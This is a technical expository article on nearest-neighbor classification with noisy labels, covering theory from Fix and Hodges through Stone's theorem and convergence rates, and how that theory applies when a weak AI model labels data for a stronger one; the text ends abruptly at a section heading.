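# Nearest-neighbor classification with noisy labels: what the theory guarantees, and whether it applies to weak AI supervisors

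## Nearest-neighbor voting and the kinds of label error

Nearest-neighbor classification labels a new item by finding the most similar examples in a set that is already labeled and taking a majority vote of their labels. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced the method in 1951. The recorded labels are often wrong because people make coding mistakes, some cases are hard even for an expert, and large datasets often get their labels from an imperfect algorithm (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, *Classification with imperfect training labels*, 2018).

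A recent version of the problem arises in AI training, when a small model labels data for a larger one. Suppose the small model labels 10,000 examples as class 0 or class 1 and gets 84% of them right. Can a vote among neighbors do better than 84%?

The vote's accuracy depends on where the 1,600 wrong labels lie. Suppose they are scattered at random, and each new item has the same true class as its five nearest examples. Then a vote of five fails only when three or more of the labels are wrong, which happens 3.2% of the time, so the vote is right on almost 97% of items. If the wrong labels instead fill a single region, an item there has five wrongly labeled neighbors, the vote repeats the error, and accuracy stays at 84%. Accuracy can even drop, because wherever wrong labels form a local majority without being unanimous, the vote overrules the correct ones. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020)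 allows any pattern of wrong labels in its analysis, so its results depend on a measure of how spread out those labels are.

### The voting rule and its target

Write x for an input. The k-nearest-neighbor rule orders the labeled examples by their distance from x, keeps the closest k, and answers 1 if at least half of their labels are 1 and 0 otherwise. With k = 5 and neighbors labeled 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the share of 1s is 0.6 and the answer is 1. (An odd k rules out ties.)

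Each example has a true label Y, which is its correct class, and a noisy label Ỹ, which is the class recorded in the training data. For example, the task might be to predict from a product review whether its writer would buy the product again (1) or not (0). If a reviewer would buy again but the small model recorded that she would not, then Y = 1 and Ỹ = 0. The vote uses the noisy labels, but the error rate that matters is the one on the true labels.

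Suppose the reviews form three tight clusters, with 40% praise, 20% mixed and 40% complaints. The regression function η(x) is the probability that the true label at x is 1. Let it be 0.9 for praise, 0.6 for mixed reviews and 0.05 for complaints. The text alone does not determine the label, since some people who praise a product never buy it again.

The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable true label at each x, which here is 1 for praise and mixed reviews and 0 for complaints. It errs at x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Averaging over the clusters gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. This is the Bayes risk, R*, the lowest error rate possible for any classifier that works from the text, so neither the vote nor the small model can exceed 86% accuracy.

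Excess risk is a classifier's error rate on true labels minus the Bayes risk. A classifier that agrees with the Bayes classifier except on mixed reviews, where it always answers 0, errs on 60% of those reviews instead of 40%. Its error rate is 0.18, so its excess risk is 0.04.

A method is consistent if its excess risk goes to zero as the training set grows. Even with correct labels, a vote among mixed reviews with k = 5 comes out as 0 by chance about 32% of the time, which adds about 0.013 to the error rate. With k = 25 this happens 15% of the time and adds 0.006, and with k = 101 it happens about 2% of the time and adds less than 0.001. Larger values of k need a larger training set, because otherwise some of a mixed review's 101 nearest neighbors would not be mixed reviews.

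Cannings and colleagues simulated a case without such neat clusters. They drew 90% of the points from class 0 and the rest from class 1. Each class was a round normal cloud, and the two centers were two units apart. The Bayes risk is 7.0%. Always predicting 0 would give an error rate of 10%, an excess risk of three percentage points. Because class 0 is much more common, η is only about 0.45 at the center of the class 1 cloud, and the Bayes classifier predicts 0 even there. They flipped each training label with probability 0.3. With 1,000 training points, about 300 of them mislabeled, their rule for choosing k gave 50 neighbors. The vote was somewhat less accurate than with correct labels, but the loss was fairly small, particularly with large training sets.

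### Three models of label error

Let p0 be the probability that the labeler writes 1 when the true label is 0, and p1 the probability that it writes 0 when the true label is 1. Theorists make different assumptions about what these flip rates can depend on.

Under uniform noise, every label flips with the same probability p, regardless of the review's content or true label. A labeler that is right on 84% of reviews has p = 0.16.

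Under class-conditional noise, the error rate can depend only on the true class. Suppose the small model predicts repeat purchases too rarely, with p0 = 0.04 and p1 = 0.28. Half of all reviews in the example have true label 1 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5), so the overall share of wrong labels is again 16%.

Instance-dependent noise lets the error rates vary with the example, written p0(x) and p1(x). Hard examples get more wrong labels than easy ones. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced such errors deliberately by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. As a photo of a dog loses contrast, the fur and snout disappear, and the remaining silhouette could pass for a cat. Speckle can close the open top of a handwritten 4, making it look like a 9. For the reviews, suppose the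 labeler gets 5% of the praise, 5% of the complaints and 60% of the mixed reviews wrong, whatever the mixed reviews' true class. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16, the same 16% as before.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that a previously trained model can be systematically biased on some parts of the data and can mislabel more than half of the examples there. Reversing its answers on those parts would improve the labels, but only if we knew where to reverse them. Several of the standard noise models he surveys exclude flip rates above one half. Massart noise, for instance, is instance-dependent noise whose flip rate stays below a fixed bound under one half everywhere.

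### From true labels to noisy labels

In a vote over noisy labels, the share of 1s among the neighbors estimates the noisy regression function η̃ instead of η, where η̃(x) is the probability that the noisy label at x is 1. How well the vote works depends on how far η̃ is from η.

A noisy 1 can arise in two ways. The true label may be 1 and survive, which has probability η(x)(1 − p1(x)). Or the true label may be 0 and flip, which has probability (1 − η(x))p0(x). The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

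η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − p1(x)) + (1 − η(x))p0(x)

This holds for all three models. If the flip rates do not depend on x, multiplying out and collecting the terms in η gives the class-conditional form, which Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, take as their starting point:

η̃(x) = (1 − p0 − p1)η(x) + p0

Class-conditional noise multiplies η by 1 − p0 − p1 and then adds p0. Gao and colleagues assume, as is usual, that p0 + p1 < 1. If the sum were above 1, the multiplier would be negative, and the examples most likely to be true 1s would be the least likely to carry the label 1.

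For the reviews, the uniform and class-conditional labelers have the same squeeze, 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. They differ only in the shift, which is 0.16 for the uniform labeler and 0.04 for the class-conditional one. For the instance-dependent labeler, we apply the general formula to each cluster separately.

| Cluster | Share of reviews | η | η̃, uniform (p = 0.16) | η̃, class-conditional (p0 = 0.04, p1 = 0.28) | η̃, instance-dependent (5% or 60%) |
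| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 40% | 0.90 | 0.772 | 0.652 | 0.860 |
| Mixed | 20% | 0.60 | 0.568 | 0.448 | 0.480 |
| Complaints | 40% | 0.05 | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.095 |

Given enough neighbors, the vote answers 1 wherever η̃ is above one half. Under uniform noise, it then agrees with the Bayes classifier on all three clusters and is right on 86% of reviews, two points better than the labels it learned from. Under the other two kinds of noise, η̃ falls below one half on the mixed reviews. This puts them in the disagreement set, the points where the more probable noisy label differs from the more probable true label. The vote therefore predicts the less probable true label for the mixed reviews and is right on 82% of all reviews, two points worse than the labels it learned from. More data of the same sort would not help.

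All three labelers are right on 84% of examples, so accuracy alone cannot answer the question about the 10,000 examples. Something similar holds for a quite different kind of learner, linear models trained to minimize squared error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two cases in which the labelers have the same average squared error, 5, but the model trained on their labels ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference comes from whether the large errors lie in a direction that the trained model can represent. Islam and colleagues found that two popular methods for training on noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, could fail on their degraded-image data in ways that did not show up at comparable noise levels when the errors came from fallible raters.

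### An uncertain answer or a mistaken labeler

Suppose η̃ is 0.6 at some point. Perhaps every label is correct and the answer itself varies: 60% of the people who write such a review would buy again, so η = 0.6. Or perhaps all of them would buy again and the labeler gets 40% of them wrong, so η = 1 and p1 = 0.4. In both cases, about 60% of the labels in a large vote are for class 1, and 1 is the best prediction. That prediction is wrong 40% of the time in the first case, where no method can do better, but is never wrong in the second. Noisy labels at that one point, however many, would not show which case holds.

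The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses similar terms for them. Gao and colleagues use "Tsybakov noise condition" for a condition on the task, which limits how much of the data lies where η is close to one half. Diochnos uses "Tsybakov noise" for a condition on the labeler, which limits how much of the data lies where the flip rate (which he writes as η) is close to one half. For most of his chapter, he assumes that each example has one certain answer. In that case, η̃ is exactly as far from one half as the flip rate is, so much of the same mathematics applies to both conditions.

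The kind of uncertainty in a case can also depend on what x contains. The animal in the degraded photos is always a dog. If the classifier receives the original photo, η is essentially 0 or 1, and the label "cat" is a labeler's mistake. If it receives only the silhouette, the missing detail makes the answer uncertain for the classifier too, and η is somewhere in between.

### Weak supervisors, strong models and representations

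The small and large models of the opening question are usually called the weak supervisor and the strong model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) finetuned a small pretrained language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned a larger model on those labels. The setup stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A neighbor vote needs a distance between texts, which a model's representation supplies. The model computes a vector for each input, and inputs with nearby vectors count as neighbors. The vote works only if neighbors tend to share their true label, which is the reason to use the strong model's vectors. Burns and colleagues argue that strong pretrained models should already have good representations of the tasks that matter. If so, a review that the weak supervisor mislabeled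 may still lie among reviews with the same true label that it labeled correctly. In the weak supervisor's own representation, the inputs it confuses would tend to lie together, so its errors would form the clumps that a vote cannot repair.

Two papers give some support for this. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, observed that in the last layer before a network's output, a mislabeled example is more similar to examples of its true class than to examples of other classes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which two crude rules label a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A classifier that only counts words can reproduce these rules perfectly without improving on them, but a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model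 that turns sentences into vectors, did better than the rules.

A representation can also place unrelated examples close together. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) judge how far to trust weak labels on steps of biological reasoning from each step's 20 nearest neighbors, using vectors from a separate text encoder rather than the model they train. They warn that similar wording alone can retrieve steps with no biological connection, so they first restrict the candidates to steps about similar genes. A strong model's own vectors don't guarantee a useful vote either. EleutherAI, a research group, took votes of 50 neighbors in a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with labels from a half-billion-parameter model. On most datasets, the results were worse than those from finetuning the larger model on the same labels.

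## Why one neighbor copies errors and many outvote them (1951 to 1977)

The first theorems about neighbor votes assumed correct labels. Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a technical report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine in Texas, studied how to decide which of two populations a new individual belongs to, given a sample from each. They wanted procedures that work without assuming that both populations follow a particular type of curve, such as a normal curve, whose parameters could be estimated. They proposed several and proved that these approach the best possible performance as the samples grow. Fix and Hodges (1952), a sequel with the same title, covered small samples.

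### One neighbor and correct labels

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the simplest case, k = 1, where a new item receives the label of the closest example. They proved that, as the training set grows, the rule's error rate approaches a limit between the Bayes risk R* and 2R*(1 − R*). If R* is 14%, as for the product reviews, the limit lies between 14% and 24.1%.

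With enough data, the nearest example is so close to the new item x that its own probability of being a 1 is practically η(x). The two labels then behave like two tosses of the same biased coin, and the rule errs when the tosses differ. A 1 followed by a 0 has probability η(x)(1 − η(x)), and so does a 0 followed by a 1. The limiting error at x is therefore

2η(x)(1 − η(x))

For mixed reviews, where η = 0.6, this is 48%, against 40% for the Bayes classifier. For praise it is 18% and for complaints 9.5%, so the average over all reviews is 20.6%.

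To get the general bounds, let m be the Bayes classifier's error at x, which is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The one-neighbor error at x is 2m(1 − m). This is at most 2m, and it is at least m because m is at most one half. Averaging over x gives a lower bound of R* and an upper bound of 2R*. The sharper upper bound, 2R*(1 − R*), follows because the curve 2m(1 − m) bends downward, so its average value is at most its value at the average m, which is R*.

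Both ends of the range can occur. If η were either 0.86 or 0.14 at every point, the limit would be 24.1%. If 72% of the items had a certain answer and the other 28% were fair coin tosses, the limit would equal the Bayes risk of 14%, because every rule is wrong half the time on those coin tosses. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarized the result by saying that the nearest neighbor contains half the classification information in an infinite sample, meaning that its error is at most twice the minimum.

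Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a probability density and that this density and η are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two short proofs without these conditions, one of which he credits essentially to Charles Stone. Devroye's own proof uses the fact that the error at x differs from 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) by no more than the average gap between η at the nearest neighbor and η at x. Continuity at x makes this gap shrink as the neighbor gets closer, but the proof only needs the gap to shrink on average over smaller and smaller balls around x, which happens at almost every x even if η is very jagged.

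The limit is an average over possible training sets. Devroye shows that when inputs repeat exactly, the error from a single training set can stay away from that average. Suppose every mixed review consisted of the same two words, and the rule settled ties by taking the earliest example. The rule would then give every later copy the first one's label. The error on these reviews would be 40% if that label were 1 and 60% if it were 0, however many more examples arrived, while the average over training sets would still be 48%. Stone's remedy was a majority vote among the tied examples, which brings the error on such repeated texts down to the Bayes classifier's 40%.

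### One neighbor and noisy labels

Now add uniform noise with flip rate p. The one-neighbor rule copies the neighbor's noisy label, and this can differ from the new item's true label in two ways. The two true labels may agree and the neighbor's label may flip, which has probability (1 − 2η(1 − η))p. Or the true labels may differ and the neighbor's label may survive, which has probability 2η(1 − η)(1 − p). Adding these and averaging over x gives the limiting error:

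p + 2(1 − 2p)E[η(1 − η)]

E is the average over inputs. If the true answers are certain, η is 0 or 1 everywhere, the second term disappears, and the limit is exactly p. So a labeler that is wrong on 16% of examples produces a classifier that is wrong on 16% of new items. A larger training set brings the nearest neighbor closer, but that neighbor's label is just as likely to be wrong.

The reviews do not have certain answers, and on them the one-neighbor rule is less accurate than the labels it copies. With p = 0.16, its limiting error is 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.206 = 0.300, so it is 70% accurate, compared with 84% for the labels and 86% for a large vote over them. The labels are more accurate than the rule because each describes the reviewer who wrote that text, whereas the rule applies one reviewer's answer to another reviewer.

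Gao and colleagues later proved a version for finite training sets. They take inputs from the d-dimensional unit cube and assume that η changes by at most L times the distance between two points. With n training examples, the expected error R of the one-neighbor rule satisfies

(1 − 2p)(R* − c) ≤ R − p ≤ (1 − 2p)(2R* + c), where c = 3L√d / (2n^(1/(d+1)))

As n grows, c goes to zero, though slowly when d is large. The error then lies between R* + (1 − 2R*)p and 2R* + (1 − 4R*)p, which for the reviews is between 25.5% and 35.0%. The lower end is above R* whenever there is any noise and R* is below one half, so one-neighbor classification is inconsistent under uniform noise. Cover and Hart's bound of twice the Bayes risk also fails when error is measured against the true labels. If each input determines its true label, the Bayes risk is zero but the error is p.

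Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, deletes each training example whose label disagrees with the majority of its K nearest neighbors, then classifies new items by the nearest remaining example. In a region where every true label is 1 and 30% of the noisy labels are wrong, a correct label survives editing with K = 3 with probability 0.784 and a wrong one with probability 0.216, so the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to 10.6%. Wilson calculated that the limiting error is at most 1.20 times the Bayes risk for K = 1, 1.149 times for K = 3 and 1.066 times for K = 20, and he suggested that going beyond three might not be worth the complexity. His analysis does not distinguish true labels from noisy ones, so with noisy labels these ratios describe how well the rule predicts the noisy label. Where wrong labels form a local majority, the procedure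 tends to delete the correct ones.

### How a majority outvotes independent errors

A larger vote can reduce the error further without deleting anything. Suppose all k neighbors have the same true label as the new item, and each noisy label is wrong independently with probability p. For odd k, the vote fails when at least (k + 1)/2 labels are wrong. The probability of this is the sum, over j from (k + 1)/2 to k, of

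C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j)

where C(k, j) counts the ways to choose which j labels are wrong. With k = 5 and p = 0.3, the terms for three, four and five wrong labels are 0.1323, 0.0284 and 0.0024, which add up to 0.163. The table gives the same calculation for larger votes and for a labeler that is barely better than chance.

| Neighbors (k) | Vote error, p = 0.30 | Vote error, p = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
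| 1 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.35 |
| 51 | 0.0014 | 0.24 |

At a flip rate of 0.30, a vote of 51 neighbors reduces the error to roughly 1 in 700. At 0.45, the same vote is wrong almost a quarter of the time, and it takes about 500 neighbors to get the error near 1%. Using an even number of neighbors does not help. Wilson found that a vote of four performs the same as a vote of three if the rule breaks ties at random.

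Some of the pessimism about neighbor votes with noisy labels comes from results for small k. Cannings and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis by Okamoto and Nobuhiro of relatively small problems with few neighbors, where noisy labels greatly reduce accuracy. Cannings and colleagues instead let k grow with the training set, and they find that the long-run effect of noise is fairly modest.

The calculation relies heavily on the label errors being independent. If the wrong labels fill whole regions, as in one version of the opening example, a vote among more neighbors only repeats the errors.

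The size of the training set also limits how large k can usefully be. If k equals the number of training examples, every example votes on every item, so all items get the same answer.

### Stone's theorem

No fixed k makes the vote consistent under noise. With k = 15 and a flip rate of 0.30, the error in the calculation above stays at 5% however large the training set is. So k has to grow with the number of examples n, but more slowly. Stone (1977) showed in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* that if k goes to infinity and k/n goes to zero, the excess risk of the vote goes to zero for every distribution of inputs and labels, as long as the inputs lie in a finite-dimensional Euclidean space.

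Choosing k near the square root of n meets both conditions. With 10,000 examples, 100 of them vote (1%), and with a million, 1,000 vote (0.1%). The rule Cannings and colleagues used in their simulation, k = n^(2/3)/2 rounded down, also meets both conditions but uses more neighbors (5,000 out of a million).

Stone worked with weighted averages of the labels. The k-nearest-neighbor rule is the special case that gives weight 1/k to each of the k closest examples and zero to the rest. For consistency, no single label should keep a noticeable weight, or its randomness would never average out. Letting k grow shrinks each weight toward zero. The weight on examples beyond any fixed distance from x must also vanish, which happens because k/n goes to zero.

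The proof also requires that no small group of examples serve as neighbors for a large share of all inputs. Otherwise, unusual values of η at those few points could distort the vote almost everywhere. Geometry rules this out in Euclidean space. On a line, ignoring ties, a point can be the nearest neighbor of at most two others, one on each side. A similar limit holds in d dimensions, and it depends only on d.

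The theorem holds even if the data have no density and η is discontinuous, jumping from 0 to 1 between nearby points. Because it is this general, it gives no convergence rate, so we can't use it to determine whether 10,000 examples are enough for a given problem.

According to *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020), Zhao in 1987 and several later authors strengthened the result to strong consistency under the same conditions on k. Strong consistency means that the excess risk goes to zero with probability one as the training set grows, and not only on average over training sets. In *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020) adapted Stone's proof to a class of more general spaces. Infinite-dimensional spaces can need extra conditions, but a language model's representation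 vectors have a fixed, finite length, so Stone's original theorem covers them under Euclidean distance.

### What the theorem guarantees when the labels are noisy

Stone's theorem holds for every distribution, so it also holds when the recorded labels are noisy, provided that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. In that case, the label in the theorem is the noisy label, Ỹ. The vote becomes as good as any classifier can be at predicting Ỹ for a new item, but the theorem does not guarantee how well it predicts the true label.

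As an extreme case, suppose each input fully determines its true label, and the labeler reverses every label. The noisy labels are then perfectly predictable, so the vote's error rate on them goes to zero, as Stone's theorem guarantees, but its error rate on the true labels goes to 100%.

Cannings and colleagues use the term "corrupted Bayes classifier" for the rule that answers 1 wherever η̃ is at least one half. This is the best possible predictor of the noisy label, and its error rate on noisy labels is the average of min(η̃, 1 − η̃). For the three review labelers, each of which is right on 84% of examples, it performs as follows:

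| Labeler | Error on noisy labels | Error on true labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 25.5% | 14% |
| Class-conditional | 25.8% | 18% |
| Instance-dependent | 19.0% | 18% |

A large enough vote approaches these figures. The instance-dependent labeler produces the most predictable labels because it errs mostly on the mixed reviews and rarely elsewhere. The vote that learned from its labels would therefore appear to be the best of the three when tested on held-out noisy labels. On true labels, it is four percentage points worse than the vote that learned from uniform noise.

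This loss is a separate term in the most general bound Cannings and colleagues prove. A classifier's excess risk on true labels can come partly from failing to match the corrupted Bayes classifier, and for these reviews more data removes that part. The rest is the excess risk of the corrupted Bayes classifier itself, which is zero for the uniform labeler and 0.04 for the other two.

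## How smoothness, density and dimension limit the vote (2007 to 2019)

By Stone's theorem, the vote predicts its labels about as well as any predictor can, given enough data. The amount needed depends on how fast η changes between inputs and on how the inputs are distributed. Most work on this question assumes correct labels, as do the examples below unless they mention noise.

### More votes, more distant neighbors

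A sample of 10,000 reviews from the three clusters might include 2,000 mixed ones. For a mixed review, where η = 0.6, a vote among the 1,001 nearest neighbors almost never comes out as 0. But with k = 2,500, at least 500 of the voters must come from another cluster. If these are 500 complaints, the expected share of 1s drops to (2,000 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.05)/2,500 = 0.49, and the vote usually comes out as 0.

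So raising k reduces one error and increases another. The chance error in the share of 1s shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. But the k neighbors fill a ball around x that contains roughly a fraction k/n of the data, and η can change more inside a larger ball. Real data rarely form tight clusters, so this second error usually grows gradually instead of appearing suddenly at k = 2,000.

### Smoothness over distance and over data

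Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, limit the second error with two assumptions. One is Hölder smoothness. For an exponent β of at most 1, it requires that

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β

With β = 1, this limits the slope of η to L. Smaller values of β allow sharper changes over short distances. (For β above 1, the definition compares η with a polynomial approximation.)

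The other assumption is that the inputs occupy a bounded region and have a density there that stays between two positive constants. The region must also contain at least a fixed fraction of every small ball centered in it, which rules out infinitely thin spikes. Together these conditions ensure that a small ball of radius r in d dimensions contains at least a constant times r^d of the data. A ball containing a fraction k/n of the data therefore has a radius of at most a constant times (k/n)^(1/d), and η changes within it by at most a constant times (k/n)^(β/d).

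Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, argue that distance is the wrong thing to measure here. If we stretched the whole input space by a factor of ten, L would change but every point would keep the same neighbors. What matters is how much η changes relative to the amount of data in between. They proposed a condition that Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, call measure-smoothness. It has an exponent λ and a constant ω, and it requires for every pair of points that

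|η(x₀) − η(x₁)| ≤ ω · μ(B)^λ

where B is the ball centered at x₀ that reaches as far as x₁, and μ(B) is the fraction of the data in it.

The review clusters satisfy this with λ = 1 and ω = 2.75. Within each cluster, η is constant. The pair that requires the largest ω is a mixed review and a complaint, whose η values differ by 0.55. A ball around the mixed review that reaches the complaint contains the entire mixed cluster, which is 20% of the data, so the condition allows a difference of at least 2.75 × 0.2 = 0.55.

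Hölder smoothness and a density bounded away from zero imply measure-smoothness with λ = β/d, though the edges of the region require some care. The new condition is more general because it requires neither a density nor a space with coordinates.

It is still stricter than a vote requires. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta give the example of two classes occupying separate intervals on a line. However erratic the data are elsewhere, the vote can go wrong only at points so close to the border that a ball with about k/n of the data reaches well into the other class. They define the "effective boundary" as the set of points where the average of η over such balls is not clearly on the correct side of one half. With high probability, the fraction of data on which the vote disagrees with the Bayes classifier is little more than the fraction in this set. They also prove a lower bound using a similar set, so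 the difficulty near the border does not come only from the proof technique.

### A bound at a single point

Reeve and Kabán use measure-smoothness to bound the error of the vote at one input. Let η̂(x) be the share of 1s among the k nearest neighbors of x. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

|η̂(x) − η(x)| ≤ √(log(3/δ)/(2k)) + ω(2k/n)^λ

for any k between 4 log(3/δ) + 1 and n/2. The logarithms are natural.

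The proof begins with the ball around x that reaches its k-th neighbor, which on average contains about k/n of the data distribution. It contains more than 2k/n only if fewer than k examples landed in a region where we would expect 2k. A standard tail bound puts the probability of this at no more than δ/3 once k reaches the stated minimum. If the ball contains at most 2k/n, measure-smoothness guarantees that η at each neighbor is within ω(2k/n)^λ of η(x), and so is the average over the neighbors.

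Given the positions, the labels are independent, and each is 1 with probability equal to η at its position. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities is far from its expected value. Here it gives a probability of at most 2δ/3 that the share of 1s differs from the average of η by more than √(log(3/δ)/(2k)). Adding the two errors gives the bound, and the two failure probabilities add up to δ.

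This argument doesn't require correct labels. If the labels are noisy but independent, the same bound holds with η̃ in place of η, provided η̃ is measure-smooth. Reeve and Kabán note that class-conditional noise preserves λ and multiplies ω by 1 − p0 − p1. Uniform noise does too, but it also pulls η̃ toward one half, so the vote must estimate η̃ more precisely to fall on the correct side of one half.

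Let n = 10,000, k = 100, δ = 0.05 and ω = 1. The chance term is √(4.09/200) = 0.143. In two dimensions with β = 1, λ is 1/2 and the distance term is √0.02 = 0.141. The share of 1s is then within about 0.285 of η(x), which guarantees the right answer wherever η is above 0.785 or below 0.215.

In twenty dimensions, λ is 1/20. The chance term is unchanged, but the distance term becomes 0.02^(1/20) = 0.82. Since η is never more than 0.5 away from one half, the bound gives no information about the vote. Using fewer neighbors hardly helps, because the distance term is still 0.75 at k = 18, the smallest k the theorem allows. We would need about 2 × 10^19 examples to bring the distance term down to 0.141 with k = 100.

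If data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube containing 1% of them has sides of length 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.79 in twenty. In twenty dimensions, the "nearest" 1% of the data therefore stretches across most of the range of every coordinate.

This is a worst-case bound, and a vote can do much better. The distance term assumes that every neighbor's η differs from η(x) in the same direction, but the differences for neighbors on opposite sides of x often partly cancel.

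### The best k and the margin condition

The bound is smallest, up to constants, when its two terms are about equal. Setting 1/√k equal to ω(k/n)^λ and solving for k gives

k ≈ ω^(−2/(2λ+1)) · n^(2λ/(2λ+1))

and an error at x of order n^(−λ/(2λ+1)). For λ = 1/2 and ω = 1 this is the square root of n, so k = 100 was about the right choice for 10,000 examples. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data when λ = 1/2, and about 4 million times as much when λ = 1/20.

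An error in estimating η does not always cause a wrong prediction. If η(x) = 0.9 and the estimate is 0.7, the vote still answers 1. Errors matter where η is close to one half, and the margin condition limits how much of the data lies there. For some exponent α ≥ 0 and constant C, it requires for every ξ > 0 that

μ({x : 0 < |η(x) − 1/2| < ξ}) ≤ C · ξ^α

Suppose reviews are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (furious) to 1 (delighted), with η(x) = x. The fraction of reviews with η within ξ of one half is 2ξ, so α = 1 and C = 2. If η(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, which is nearly flat in the middle, 58% of reviews have η within 0.1 of one half, up from 20%, and α falls to 1/3. When α = 0, the condition requires nothing. The condition excludes points where η is exactly one half because both answers are equally good there.

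If the estimate of η is within ε of the truth everywhere, the vote can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where η is within ε of one half, which is at most about Cε^α of the data. Each disagreement raises the chance of error at x by |2η(x) − 1|, which is at most 2ε. The excess risk is therefore at most about 2Cε^(1+α). On the even scale with η(x) = x and ε = 0.1, the vote could disagree with the Bayes classifier on up to 20% of reviews, but the excess risk is at most 0.02.

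Substituting the error at the best k for ε gives an excess risk of order

n^(−λ(α+1)/(2λ+1))

This last step is not a full proof, because the pointwise bound holds with high probability at each x separately, not at all points simultaneously. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta fully prove the rate for the vote, averaged over training sets.

With λ = β/d, the exponent becomes β(1+α)/(2β+d). Audibert and Tsybakov had already shown that no classifier can improve on this in the worst case under their assumptions, as long as αβ is at most d. They attained the rate with a rule that fits a polynomial near each point. They also disproved a conjecture that methods that first estimate η and then compare it with one half, as the neighbor vote does, generally learn more slowly than methods that directly minimize errors on the training set.

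When β = α = 1, the exponent is 2/(d + 2). This case matters because α and β limit each other. Audibert and Tsybakov show that α cannot exceed 1 when β = 1 and η crosses one half in the interior of the data region. If the slope of η is bounded, η must pass gradually through the values near one half, where some of the data lie. The table ignores constants.

| Dimension d | Exponent 2/(d + 2) | Best k for n = 10,000 | Extra data needed to halve the excess risk |
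| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 464 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 100 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.29 | 14 | 11 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 5 | 64 times |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2 | 2,048 times |

In twenty dimensions the formula recommends about two neighbors. With so few votes there is almost no protection against wrong labels.

If η stays at least a fixed distance from one half everywhere, the excess risk falls exponentially with n. This usually requires an empty gap between the two classes. The three review clusters meet this condition because η always differs from one half by at least 0.1. For 10,000 reviews, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's formula for this case gives k = 91, but its bound on the disagreement with the Bayes classifier is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls to 0.2% at about 300,000 reviews. The exponents in this theory are more informative than the constants, since a direct calculation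 shows that a vote of 91 already disagrees with the Bayes classifier on only about half a percent of reviews.

### The dimension that counts

A language model's representation vectors can have thousands of coordinates. If d were the number of coordinates, the table would rule out neighbor votes on these vectors.

But d entered the argument through the amount of data in a ball of radius r. Suppose the inputs have twenty coordinates but all lie on a smooth two-dimensional sheet. The amount of data in a small ball around one of them is proportional to r², so λ is 1/2 (again with β = 1) and the distance term in the earlier example falls from 0.82 to 0.141. Measure-smoothness accounts for this because its definition does not involve coordinates.

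Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved a result of this kind for estimating η by averaging the neighbors' labels. Earlier work had proved it only for the one-neighbor estimate, which is not consistent. Kpotufe defines dimension by how fast the amount of data in a ball grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the amount of data by about 2 along a curve, 4 on a sheet and a million in a full twenty-dimensional region. If 50 examples lie within some small distance of x and 200 within twice that distance, the data around x look two-dimensional.

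This dimension can differ from place to place. As *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) summarizes the result, where the local dimension is d(x), the k neighbors lie within a radius of about (k/n)^(1/d(x)), and the method attains the rate n^(−2/(2+d(x))). The exponent is the one in the table, with the local dimension in place of the number of coordinates, and here it describes the squared error in estimating η. The method attains this rate without estimating d(x), although a suitable k still depends on the dimension.

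*Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (Jiang, 2017) proves a similar rate for data on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional space. The rate depends on d, but D still matters because the theorem requires k to be at least 256 × D × log²(4/δ) × log n. For D = 20, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 examples, this is about 900,000 neighbors, far more than the dataset contains. The theorem therefore describes how errors shrink in very large samples and gives no guarantee for a dataset of this size.

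### Sparse regions

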